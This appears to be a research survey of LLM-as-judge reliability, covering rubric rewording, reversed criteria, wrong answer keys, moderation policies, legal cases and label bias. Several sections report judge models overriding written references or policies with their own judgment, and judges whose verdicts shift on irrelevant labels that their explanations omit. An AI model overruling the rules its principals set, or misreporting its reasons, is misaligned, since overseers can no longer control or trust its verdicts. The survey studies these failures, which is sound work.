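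Han and Kim (2026) show why agreement among judges is a poor substitute for human marking. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, they had five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, grade news summaries, then reworded the parts of the rubric on which the judges disagreed most. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with expert ratings showed no detectable change. Rewording the same number of other clauses produced little of this gain. On medical conversations and casual chat, the edits had no clear effect even on agreement among the judges.

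### Predicting verdicts without the replies

If a verdict depends on the reply, the criterion alone shouldn't predict it perfectly. The 2026 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* measured how well a classifier could predict verdicts from the criteria alone. Qwen2.5-7B first judged replies from four small models against about 43,000 criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench. The researchers then trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict each verdict from the wording of the criterion, without seeing the conversation or the reply.

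On criteria held back from training, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 82.6% for verdicts on replies by Google's Gemma to 90.0% for those by a medical version of Llama. Raw accuracy is misleading because one verdict was much more common than the other. Always guessing the common verdict would have been right for 89.4% of Gemma's replies in the main HealthBench set. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "met" and on "not met", so always giving the same guess scores 50%. By this measure, the classifier scored between 80.1% and 88.1%.

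Even a perfect judge could produce a figure this high. Suppose half the criteria ask for advice to see a doctor, which 90% of replies include, and half ask for a specific dose, which 10% include. Guessing "met" for every doctor criterion and "not met" for every dose criterion would give 90% for both accuracy and balanced accuracy.

A comparison with physicians' verdicts on the same criteria would be more informative. If the classifier predicted the judge much better than it predicted the physicians, the judge would probably be relying on how the criterion was worded. The paper doesn't make this comparison. Human ratings can be quite predictable even without reading the replies being rated. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, giving every chatbot reply in one dataset the same set of scores matched 60.0% of the human labels, while the best of three LLM judges matched 54.6%.

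### Reversing the criterion or the answer

The same paper reports two further experiments meant to rule out differences in difficulty between criteria. One used 1,000 conversations with replies from Gemma and Llama. Mistral-7B rewrote each criterion to require the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B judged each reply under both versions.

| Verdicts under the two versions | Gemma's replies | Llama's replies |
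|---|---|---|
| Met under one, not met under the other | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Not met under both | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Met under both | 0.8% | 3.1% |

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* counts a verdict as inconsistent whenever it stays the same after the criterion is reversed, which gives rates of 83.2% and 67.8%. In nearly all of these cases, the judge marked the reply "not met" both times, which can be correct. For example, a reply that mentions no dose fails both "states that the maximum dose is 4 grams" and the reversal "states that the maximum dose is something other than 4 grams". The correct verdict is certain to flip only when the reversal is a strict negation, such as "does not state that the maximum dose is 4 grams". The results don't separate the two kinds of reversal, so an unknown share of the supposed inconsistencies are correct verdicts. Marking a criterion and its opposite as both met is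 more clearly an error, and the judge seldom did that.

A judge that tended to reject negatively worded criteria without checking the reply would also produce the pattern in the table. In the classifier data, criteria containing "not" or "fail" received "not met" more often than others, and reversing a criterion often adds such a word.

The other experiment kept the criterion the same and changed the reply to reverse the correct verdict. For each pair, Mistral-7B wrote one reply to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, got both verdicts right in 37.7% of 493 pairs. In 17.8% it got both wrong, accepting the violating reply and rejecting the satisfying one. Random guessing would produce each of these outcomes 25% of the time. The judge accepted about 59% of the replies written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it.

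This is a real failure, but a judge that performs so close to chance provides little evidence about whether judges in general follow rules or match cues. Part of the failure may be noise, because the researchers sampled outputs at random according to the model's probabilities and didn't report how often repeating the same prompt changed the verdict. Although the researchers inspected Mistral-7B's replies, some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

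### Families of criteria

Uyar's test with pairs of true biographies removes some of these ambiguities, because exactly one biography should win under each rubric. Each pair forms a criterion family with its four rubrics: a base version, two paraphrases and a counterfactual under which the other biography should win.

Uyar built biographies from the public database Wikidata for a task named BioRubric and tested two open models on 600 families of biographies and rubrics. In one family, two biographies of the writer Loretta Graziano Breuning give the same occupation, but one says that Breuning worked in the field of happiness and the other says management. The base rubric gives more weight to happiness, and the counterfactual rubric gives more weight to management.

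| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy: correct under the base rubric | 78.3% | 72.7% |
| Group criterion fidelity: correct under all four rubrics | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| Sensitivity: correct under the counterfactual, among families correct under the base | 74.0% | 42.9% |
| Invariance: correct under both paraphrases, among the same families | 89.6% | 77.5% |

Requiring four correct verdicts lowers any imperfect judge's score, so Qwen's drop from 78.3% to 49.8% is less serious than it looks. If Qwen were right 78.3% of the time on each version and its errors were independent, it would judge all four versions in a family correctly 37.6% of the time.

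Sensitivity is more revealing. A judge's sensitivity should be close to its base accuracy if its mistakes are random and the counterfactual is no harder than the base version. Qwen's was only about 4 points lower. Llama's was about 30 points lower, so many of its correct choices under the base rubric must have had little to do with the weights.

Much of the explanation is the order in which the biographies appeared. Uyar showed each pair in both orders and read off the probability that the model gave to each biography's label, A or B. A biography's score was the average of the two logarithms:

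score = ½ [log P(its label when shown first) + log P(its label when shown second)]

The biography with the higher average probability across the two orders counted as the judge's choice. Suppose a model chooses biography X over biography Y with probability 0.95 when X comes first and 0.10 when X comes second. X wins with an average of 0.525 to Y's 0.475, even though the model preferred whichever biography came first in both orders.

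Llama's preference changed with the order in 94.4% of cases and Qwen's in 29.2%. Qwen's rate was highest under the counterfactual rubric, at 38.8%. Uyar examined 50 failures from each model and attributed 68% of Qwen's and 72% of Llama's to order. Another 30% of Qwen's and 6% of Llama's were direct failures to apply the criterion, though Uyar counted failures that showed both problems as order effects. Order doesn't fully explain Qwen's failures, because even in the 184 families where its choices never depended on order, the gap between base accuracy and whole-family accuracy was 21.7 points, compared with 28.5 points overall.

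Both models did much better on an easier task in which the criterion was an answer key and only one of two answers matched it. They were right on every base version and on at least 97% of whole families. In a few of the remaining failures, a judge overruled the key. For example, Qwen kept choosing the dobra, the actual currency of São Tomé and Príncipe, after the key had changed to the Eastern Caribbean dollar.

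On the biographies, telling the judge more firmly to follow the criterion exactly raised Qwen's whole-family accuracy from 49.8% to 67.0% but lowered Llama's from 21.7% to 13.2%. With the stricter prompt, Llama relied even more on the order of the biographies, which is unrelated to the criterion, and chose the first one 99.4% of the time.

Uyar, an independent researcher, tested only two open models of modest size. Uyar also read the models' answers immediately after the prompt, so the models had no chance to reason about the weights. A judge that first wrote down which facts each biography contains and how many points they earn might do much better. A developer could easily reuse the design to build similar families and validate a judge on a particular rubric.

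### Tests on newer judges

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested that year's frontier models with families of reversed criteria. Three other experiments address parts of the same question with newer judges.

In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) kept pairs of replies fixed and changed the criterion. The replies answered questions about images, and people had chosen the better reply on each criterion separately. The dataset contains 782 conflicts, where people preferred one reply on one criterion and the other reply on another, for instance because one was more expressive but the other invented fewer details. To match a conflict, a judge has to agree with the human preference under both criteria. A judge that ignored the criterion would prefer the same reply both times and match none.

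| Judge | Open-ended questions: conflicts matched | If errors were independent | Reasoning questions: conflicts matched | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 46.9% | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| o4-mini | 43.1% | 48.5% | 65.8% | 65.4% |

The "if errors were independent" columns square each model's average accuracy on single criteria. This is a rough benchmark because the average includes criteria that weren't in conflict. On reasoning questions, o4-mini matched about as many conflicts as its ordinary error rate would predict, so there is little sign that it ignored the switch in criteria. On open-ended questions, both models fell short of the benchmark, probably because an overall preference for one reply carried over from one criterion to the other. The replies were also unusually hard to tell apart, since Xiong and colleagues had discarded pairs on which three strong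 models agreed about overall quality.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges' verdicts stay the same when only the numbers on the scale change. They made 1 the best score and 5 the worst but kept the descriptions of good and bad work the same. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a 2 where it previously gave a 4. The researchers converted each reversed score s to the normal scale as 6 − s and counted how often it matched the original score.

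A judge's score can also change when the rubric stays the same, so the researchers ran the normal rubric twice and used the match rate as a baseline. The experiments on Qwen2.5-7B had no such baseline. On news summaries, the open model Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the normal rubric was repeated but only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, a drop of about 17 points. GPT-5.4 had a similar match rate after the reversal, 81.9%, but its baseline was only 86.2%, so it dropped about 4 points.

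Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal lowered agreement below the baseline in 34 of 35 combinations. GPT-5.4's agreement fell by less than 5 points on the four benchmarks with five-point scales and by 15.5 points on the one with a ten-point scale. High numbers usually go with good work, and most of these judges relied on that association to some extent even when the rubric reversed it.

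The strongest evidence that a rubric's content can control a frontier judge comes from the security reports. Asgari and colleagues replaced their six questions with twelve that Claude Opus 5.5 had written from the same inventories. The share of correct reports that Sonnet 5.5 passed fell from 95.8% to 4.2%, and the figures for Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were within a few points of these. Without a rubric, all three judges had passed every correct report. A report had to satisfy every question to pass, and nearly all the questions on which correct reports failed required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

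The generated checklist's greater length doesn't explain the difference, because with only four of its questions, 20.8% of correct reports passed, far fewer than with all six original questions. The format doesn't explain it either. When the researchers rewrote each checklist as a paragraph, the pass rates were 97.9% for the original and 4.2% for the generated one.

The judges' own standards affected verdicts much more when the rubric was vague. When the rubric was a general quality scale from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%.

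All three models come from one company, and there were only 24 correct reports. Many of the questions ask whether a report mentions a particular thing, which a judge could often answer by spotting related words. The researchers added and removed requirements but never reversed one. Requiring reports to leave out any repair advice would be a harder test, because a judge that only looked for the topic would give the wrong verdict.

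## Whether the written rule wins when the model disagrees with it

The hardest divergence cases arise when a rubric contradicts what the judge learned in training. An answer key might give the wrong answer to a question the model can answer correctly, or a moderation policy might permit posts the model would normally remove. Researchers often call the model's own answer its "belief", meaning the answer it gives when the prompt doesn't supply one.

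Experiments that reversed or reweighted criteria only occasionally produced a conflict between the written rule and the model's own judgment. For example, Qwen kept choosing São Tomé's real currency after the answer key had changed. Other studies have created such conflicts on purpose.

### Wrong answer keys

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took about 3,450 questions from four public collections and gave each one a second, wrong reference answer. For each question, they also prepared two one-sentence candidate answers, one matching each reference. The judge saw one reference and one candidate at a time and had to mark the candidate correct if it matched the reference and incorrect if it didn't, even if the reference was wrong.

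The wrong references were of two main kinds. A random swap replaced the correct answer with one of the same type from another question in the same collection, so a question about the number of University of California campuses had the answer 126 instead of 10. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland. Lee and colleagues kept a plausible swap only if all 13 judges in the study rejected it as an answer to the question.

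The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the judges lost when a wrong reference replaced the official one. NQ-Open contains general questions, and SciQ contains science questions.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random swap | NQ-Open, plausible swap | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
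| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.2 | 5.3 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

On SciQ, GPT-4o was right 98.5% of the time with the official references and 49.8% with random swaps. Marking every candidate "incorrect" would have scored 50%.

Judges with low accuracy failed in different ways. The next table shows how often four judges accepted each candidate when the SciQ reference had been randomly swapped.

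| Judge | Accepted the answer that matched the wrong reference | Accepted the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

A judge that always followed the reference would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, and one that relied only on its own knowledge would do the opposite. GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, as though an answer had to match both the reference and the facts. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, accepted most answers that matched either one. Both judges used the reference, but neither relied on it alone.

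### Why the failures look like a conflict of priorities

A judge could fail this test because it can't carry out the procedure, or because it can but gives its own answer priority. Lee and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the two. They asked each judge the questions without a reference and kept those where its answer differed from the official one. They then used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference.

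The judge still had to compare a candidate with a reference that differed from the official answer, but on NQ-Open the loss of accuracy nearly vanished. A judge that couldn't make this comparison would have failed here too, so the earlier failures must have depended on the content of the reference.

The control's effect is smaller than it first appears. GPT-4o lost 37.3 points on NQ-Open with random swaps but 13.0 with plausible ones. The plausible swaps are the fair comparison because a judge's own wrong answers are usually believable.

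On these questions, the official answer contradicted the judge's, so a judge that always preferred its own answer should have done worse with the official reference. Puzzlingly, accuracy was about the same with both references, probably because the judge's own answers were tentative and the official ones seemed acceptable once they appeared in the prompt. In one example, GPT-4o had answered "secularism" where the key had "separationism". A judge probably overrides a reference only when the reference contradicts something firmly established in the judge's training, not whenever the two disagree.

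Two other results support this. Judges lost more accuracy when the swapped reference named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it named an obscure one. They lost less accuracy on questions about fast-changing facts, where a model's training is less reliable.

Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference helped somewhat, as expected if the problem is one of priorities. The instruction cut its loss on randomly swapped SciQ questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2 points but reduced the loss on plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8.

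The written reasoning shows the judge overruling the reference answer. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate named the actor Bing Russell. The judge noted that the two matched, but it called the reference wrong and marked the candidate incorrect because the answer should be Shere Khan. Lee and colleagues inspected 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the judge openly overrode the reference in all of them. A judge that does this is not following the rubric as written, though whether it should defer to a mistaken reference is a separate question.

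### Moderation policies that differ from a model's defaults

Training also gives models defaults about what is acceptable, and a written policy can conflict with them. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026), a September study from eBay, measured how often a policy changes a model's decision to remove or allow content. The study tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on 500 medical claims and 500 posts from a hate-speech dataset.

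Each model first decided whether to remove or allow every item without a policy in the prompt, which revealed its defaults. It then decided again under two written policies for each topic:

- For medical claims, the permissive policy removed only claims that contradict the scientific consensus. The restrictive one removed anything contested, anecdotal or unverified.
- For hate speech, the permissive policy removed only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics. The restrictive one removed slurs, derogatory language and offensive content whatever the intent.

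The override rate is the share of default decisions that the policy reversed. For the permissive policy, it counts default removals that became approvals, and for the restrictive policy, it counts default approvals that became removals.

| Topic | Model | Override rate, permissive policy | Override rate, restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical claims | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 10.2% |
| Medical claims | Mistral 7B | 80.0% | 67.4% |
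| Hate speech | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| Hate speech | Mistral 7B | 73.4% | 58.1% |

When a decision stayed the same, the models usually gave it a high probability. The average probability was between 60.9% and 94.7% in seven of the eight combinations and 41.1% in the other, so many of these decisions were not close.

The measure counts some correct decisions as resistance, so these figures overstate how often trained defaults beat written policies. The permissive rate covers every item that the model removed by default, and the restrictive rate covers every item that it allowed, which together make up all 500 items for each model and topic. The policy often agrees with the default on these items. For example, a claim that contradicts the scientific consensus should come down even under the permissive policy, and a well-supported claim should stay up even under the restrictive one.

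This flaw showed up when Barreto and colleagues tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning the models on examples labelled according to the target policy. For Llama 3.1 8B and the restrictive hate-speech policy, the training seemed to backfire, because the override rate fell from 48.0% to 21.3%.

The reported percentages imply that 99 of the 127 posts behind this rate were labeled "neither hateful nor offensive", so the policy gave no obvious reason to remove them. The fine-tuned model removed 5 of those 99 posts and 22 of the other 28. Before fine-tuning, the model removed 61 of the 127, so at least 33 of its removals were posts labeled "neither". The fine-tuned model probably followed the policy better than it had before, even though its score was worse.

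Llama 3.1 8B probably did sometimes follow its defaults over the restrictive medical policy. Under that policy, it removed only about 35 of the 343 claims it had allowed by default. Even if half of the 343 were well supported, it removed at most about a fifth of the rest. This is some evidence that a small model's defaults can persist under a contrary policy, but the study's override rates exaggerate how often they do.

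### Legal cases first given to federal judges

The strongest evidence that a written rule can control the verdict comes from legal research. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave language models two cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges.

In *Judge AI*, first posted in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal. Some versions of the case included a precedent for upholding the conviction, and others included a precedent for reversing it. The defendant was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal.

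Over 100 runs, GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and about 76% when it didn't. The defendant's character had no significant effect. Among the 31 federal judges, the defendant's character affected decisions, but precedent had no significant effect.

GPT-4o's verdicts moved in the direction of the precedent, but it still upheld most convictions that the precedent weighed against. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have been biased towards affirming lower courts. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it, which makes the case a loose test of whether a model follows a written rule.

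Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used a case with a more definite answer. Klerman and Spamann had designed it and given it to 61 federal judges. A passenger suffers serious injuries in a car accident while a friend is driving. A court values the passenger's pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

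Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived at the time.

| Court | Accident in | Both people lived in | Law that applies | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
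| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 |

The same accident leads to different results in the two courts, so a judge can't succeed by always choosing one state's law. The experimenters also varied which person seemed more deserving, using details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer, which made eight versions of the case.

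GPT-5 read the full briefs, statutes and earlier decisions, and decided each version 25 times. It reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs. The federal judges had done so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. They had only 50 minutes, and 48 of the 61 received a South Dakota version. Posner and Saran argue that the South Dakota standard leaves room for either answer, so some of the apparent errors may be legitimate discretion. Under Wyoming's clearer rule, 10 of 13 judges were right, compared with 22 of 48 under South Dakota's. GPT-5's record is impressive even without the comparison, but its 200 runs covered eight versions of one case, which is much narrower evidence than 200 different cases would be.

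Among the other models on this test, GPT-4.1 was right exactly half the time because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. That is correct in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming, so the Wyoming rule in its prompt had no effect on its verdicts. Llama 4 Scout also scored 50%. Gemini 3 Pro was right every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% of the time, GPT-4o 90% and o4-mini 79%.

All 21 of GPT-4o's errors were in South Dakota cases where the correct law would have capped the damages. In seven of its explanations, the model cited Nebraska's lack of a cap. It may have preferred full compensation and acted on that preference only where the doctrine was vague. In 12 of the 21 explanations, it made a simpler mistake by treating the people as living in different states because one had moved after the accident.

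### Whether doctrine learned in training counts as a written rule

GPT-5 had the relevant law in its prompt, so in one sense it applied a rule it was given. But these doctrines are textbook material that it had probably also learned in training. A wrong answer key conflicts with what the model learned, whereas the law in this prompt mostly matches it, so the verdict doesn't show whether GPT-5 relied on the prompt or its training.

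The experiment shows that GPT-5 can pick the doctrine that fits the court, apply it to the facts and ignore a sympathetic party. It doesn't show that GPT-5 would follow a written rule over a different one it learned in training. An invented doctrine would test that directly. For example, the prompt could state that Wyoming applies the law of the state where the car was registered.

The case contained one small conflict of this kind. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, but the materials described the earlier law. When Posner and Saran supplied the materials and asked whether Kansas has a cap, the model answered that it does. If the model knew about the ruling, it followed the written rule over its own knowledge. It couldn't complete passages from the ruling, which Posner and Saran took as a sign that the ruling had not influenced its answers. However, a model can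 know the outcome of a case without being able to recite the opinion.

Training may also lead models to favour formal rules over sympathy. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner, AI systems learn from the formal reasoning in published opinions and not from the motives behind real decisions. If so, training already encourages models to ignore sympathy, and their doing so is only weak evidence that they are following the prompt.

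In the war-crimes study, Posner and Saran also tested the other direction by telling GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and instructing it to take sympathy into account. Its opinions often mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it, and its verdicts still didn't depend on which defendant it was judging. The instruction didn't have its intended effect, but this is a mild failure because an instruction to consider something doesn't require any particular verdict.

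Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when instructed to decide on the basis of justice. A trained preference for formal law can't explain both results, so the prompt must have strongly influenced which standard the models applied.

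### Training on contradictory policies

If a model's defaults interfere with a written policy, developers can train it on examples where those defaults don't help. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) did this for content moderation in *CoPE*. Their model, released in December 2025, is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. It reads a policy and a post, then answers 0 or 1 for whether the post complies. They prepared the training data in four steps.

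1. They wrote a policy for each type of harm, such as hate speech, and removed its ambiguities. To find these, they had Claude 3 Opus reword the policy without changing its meaning, then had a tool based on GPT-4 label the same posts under both wordings. People reviewed the posts whose labels differed, corrected the labels and revised the policy. The team repeated this until the two sets of labels nearly matched, with an F1 score above 0.9. They call the method binocular labeling.
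2. They wrote four more versions of each policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some types of harm, they also made small changes to each version, such as deleting one group from a list of protected groups. This produced about 15 to 25 policies for each of those types.
3. They labelled the same posts under the different policies. An insult aimed at a particular group could violate one policy and comply with another that left the group off its list.
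4. They trained the model on combinations of a policy, a post and the label that the policy required.

The first step matters because a vague policy, such as a ban on "offensive" content, would let the model fall back on its general sense of what is offensive. The third makes that general sense unreliable. Suppose a post violates k of the m policies used to label it. A model that looks only at the post has to give the same answer every time, so the best accuracy it can reach on that post is

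max(k, m − k) / m

If a post violates 12 of 20 policies, a model that ignores the policy text can get at most 60% accuracy by giving the same verdict every time. To do better, it has to use the text. The incentive is weaker when most of the policies lead to the same verdict, because a model that ignores the text can still get 95% on a post that violates 19 of 20.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested the model, CoPE-A-9B, on posts and policy variations they had kept out of the training data. The scores below are F1 scores, where 100% is a perfect match with the correct labels.

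| Test | CoPE-A-9B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

CoPE-A-9B matched or beat GPT-4o on all six, although it is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. GPT-4o was too lenient on harassment, where it flagged only 17% of the posts that violated the policies, and too strict on toxicity, where more than a third of the posts it flagged complied with the policy. A general tendency to be strict or lenient wouldn't explain both.

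These results don't establish that the contradictions caused the improvement. Showing that would require a comparison with a second model, trained on the same posts but with a single consistent policy for each type of harm, and Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report one. Their scores also combine posts whose correct label changes between policies with posts that nearly every policy treats alike. Accuracy on the first group would better measure whether the model follows the policy it is given. Most of the test labels came from the team's own labelling process, and the unseen policies were variations on the training policies.

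Chakrabarti and colleagues also used only English text and yes-or-no verdicts, and they excluded policies that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. The second exclusion rules out criteria such as the correct dose in the medicine rubric.

Barreto and colleagues trained on one target policy at a time, which may explain why ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model to follow policies. A model can learn to imitate the labels for a single policy without using its text, and that training would not teach it to respond when the policy changes.

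### What separates the successes from the failures

Model size does not explain the pattern. CoPE-A-9B, with 9 billion parameters, applied varied policies well, while Qwen2.5-72B, eight times as large, often ignored a wrong answer key. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably better at following a reference that contradicts their own answer.

Their data suggest that training a model to reason before it answers makes more difference. They tested two sizes of Qwen3, each in standard and thinking versions. The table shows the accuracy lost to random swaps, in percentage points.

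| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 23.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 14.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, standard | 28.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 7.2 | 13.8 |

The larger standard model did slightly worse than the smaller one, but the larger thinking model did much better, so size seems to help when combined with this kind of training. Prompting GPT-4o to reason did not have the same effect, and with random swaps on SciQ it made the model argue against the answer key more often. The thinking versions may differ from the standard ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning is the cause. Reasoning also isn't always enough. On the choice-of-law case, the reasoning model o4-mini was right less often than GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning.

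The source of the conflict also matters. GPT-4o reached the correct result in 90% of the choice-of-law runs, where its training and the prompt largely agreed about the law. On SciQ, where a random swap made the reference contradict well-established facts, it accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the reference. A high score on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of a high score on the other, even for the same model.

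GPT-5 did well on both tests, which is the best evidence here that a capable model can follow the written standard over its own judgment. But neither test involved a policy that permits something its safety training discourages, or forbids something it would normally allow. Barreto and colleagues studied that kind of conflict only in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Accepting a wrong fact from an answer key doesn't show that GPT-5 would apply a moderation policy that conflicts with its defaults.

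## Irrelevant features that move scores, and explanations that omit them

A wrong answer key changes which verdict is correct under the rubric. Other changes should have no effect at all. If someone adds "written by an expert" below a reply about a medicine, the dose in the reply is still right or wrong, so a judge that executes the rubric should give the same verdict as before. This is invariance, which Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, express as

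P(verdict | texts, cue) = P(verdict | texts)

For any given texts, adding or changing an irrelevant cue should not change the probability of any verdict. Verdicts can vary between runs of the same prompt, so an experiment can attribute a change to the cue only if it exceeds this run-to-run variation.

A judge that follows its rubric should ignore four kinds of change:

- labels attached to the answer, such as its supposed author or date
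- the answer's length and style, unless the criterion is about them
- the order and wording of the rubric, as long as the meaning stays the same
- the names of the score levels, such as A to E in place of 5 to 1

### Labels attached to the answer

*The Judge Who Never Admits*, from February 2026, tests whether labels on responses affect LLM judges. Six models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a collection of explanations posted on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair, the prompt included one invented sentence about each response, for example that one was from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the two sentences and changed nothing else. They used six kinds of label: the response's source (a human, a human expert, an LLM or unknown), its date, and its author's age, education,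 gender and ethnicity.

The main measure is the verdict shift rate. The researchers define it as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but their tables report a net difference, which is how much more often the judge chose the first response when that response had the favoured label. For instance, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier study with two judges, found that GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when its label said 2025 and 42% when it said 1950, a shift of 30 points. No explanation mentioned a label. Because changes in opposite directions cancel out, a 30-point shift means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed.

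The other measure is the cue acknowledgment rate, the share of explanations that explicitly refer to the label. The table shows the results for the stories, with the shift in percentage points followed by the acknowledgment rate in each cell.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author | Human over LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) | 16 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 19 (3%) | 7 (0%) |
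| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 35 (6.5%) | 45 (1.5%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 (5%) | 74 (13%) | 25 (0%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) | 25 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) | 11 (0%) |

Qwen3-235B's result for education is the largest shift in the study. The 13% acknowledgment rate covers both orders of the labels, so 26 of 200 explanations mentioned education. At least 74 pairs changed verdict, which leaves at least 48 where the label changed the outcome and neither explanation mentioned it.

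All six judges also leaned towards the author labelled as older. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 29 points on the stories, but no judge mentioned age when explaining a story verdict. On the factual questions, GPT-4o preferred an "expert" answer to one of unknown origin by 18 points, compared with 7 points for an answer by an ordinary human author.

Gender labels had little effect, with shifts from about −6 to +4 points and no consistent direction. The shifts for ethnicity were also small and mixed. Because the study has no baseline of repeated prompts, these figures give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. GPT-4o's 6-point preference for human over LLM answers on ELI5 could easily be noise, but shifts of 30 points or more could not.

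Averaged over all the labels and judges, the shift was about 18 points on the factual questions and 23 on the stories. The acknowledgment rate was lower for the stories, though, at 2% compared with 10% for the questions. Most of the acknowledgments came from two open models, Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B, which mentioned education in 76% and 58% of their explanations on the factual questions.

The acknowledgment rate can overstate a label's influence as well as understate it. Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on ELI5, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

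These results are weaker evidence about rubrics than about judges in general. The ELI5 prompt was to choose the better response overall, "considering correctness and clarity", and it included no detailed criteria or instruction to ignore the labels. A judge that can't check a scientific explanation might reasonably favour one from 2025 over one from 1950, but the date is a much less convincing reason to prefer a short story.

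### The order, wording and level names of a rubric

A rubric for a five-point scale usually lists the levels from 1 to 5. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reordered or renamed the levels without changing their descriptions. The table shows the percentage of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 chatbot responses with a separate rubric for each task.

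| Change to the rubric | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 46.2 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 34.9 |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18.2 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 |

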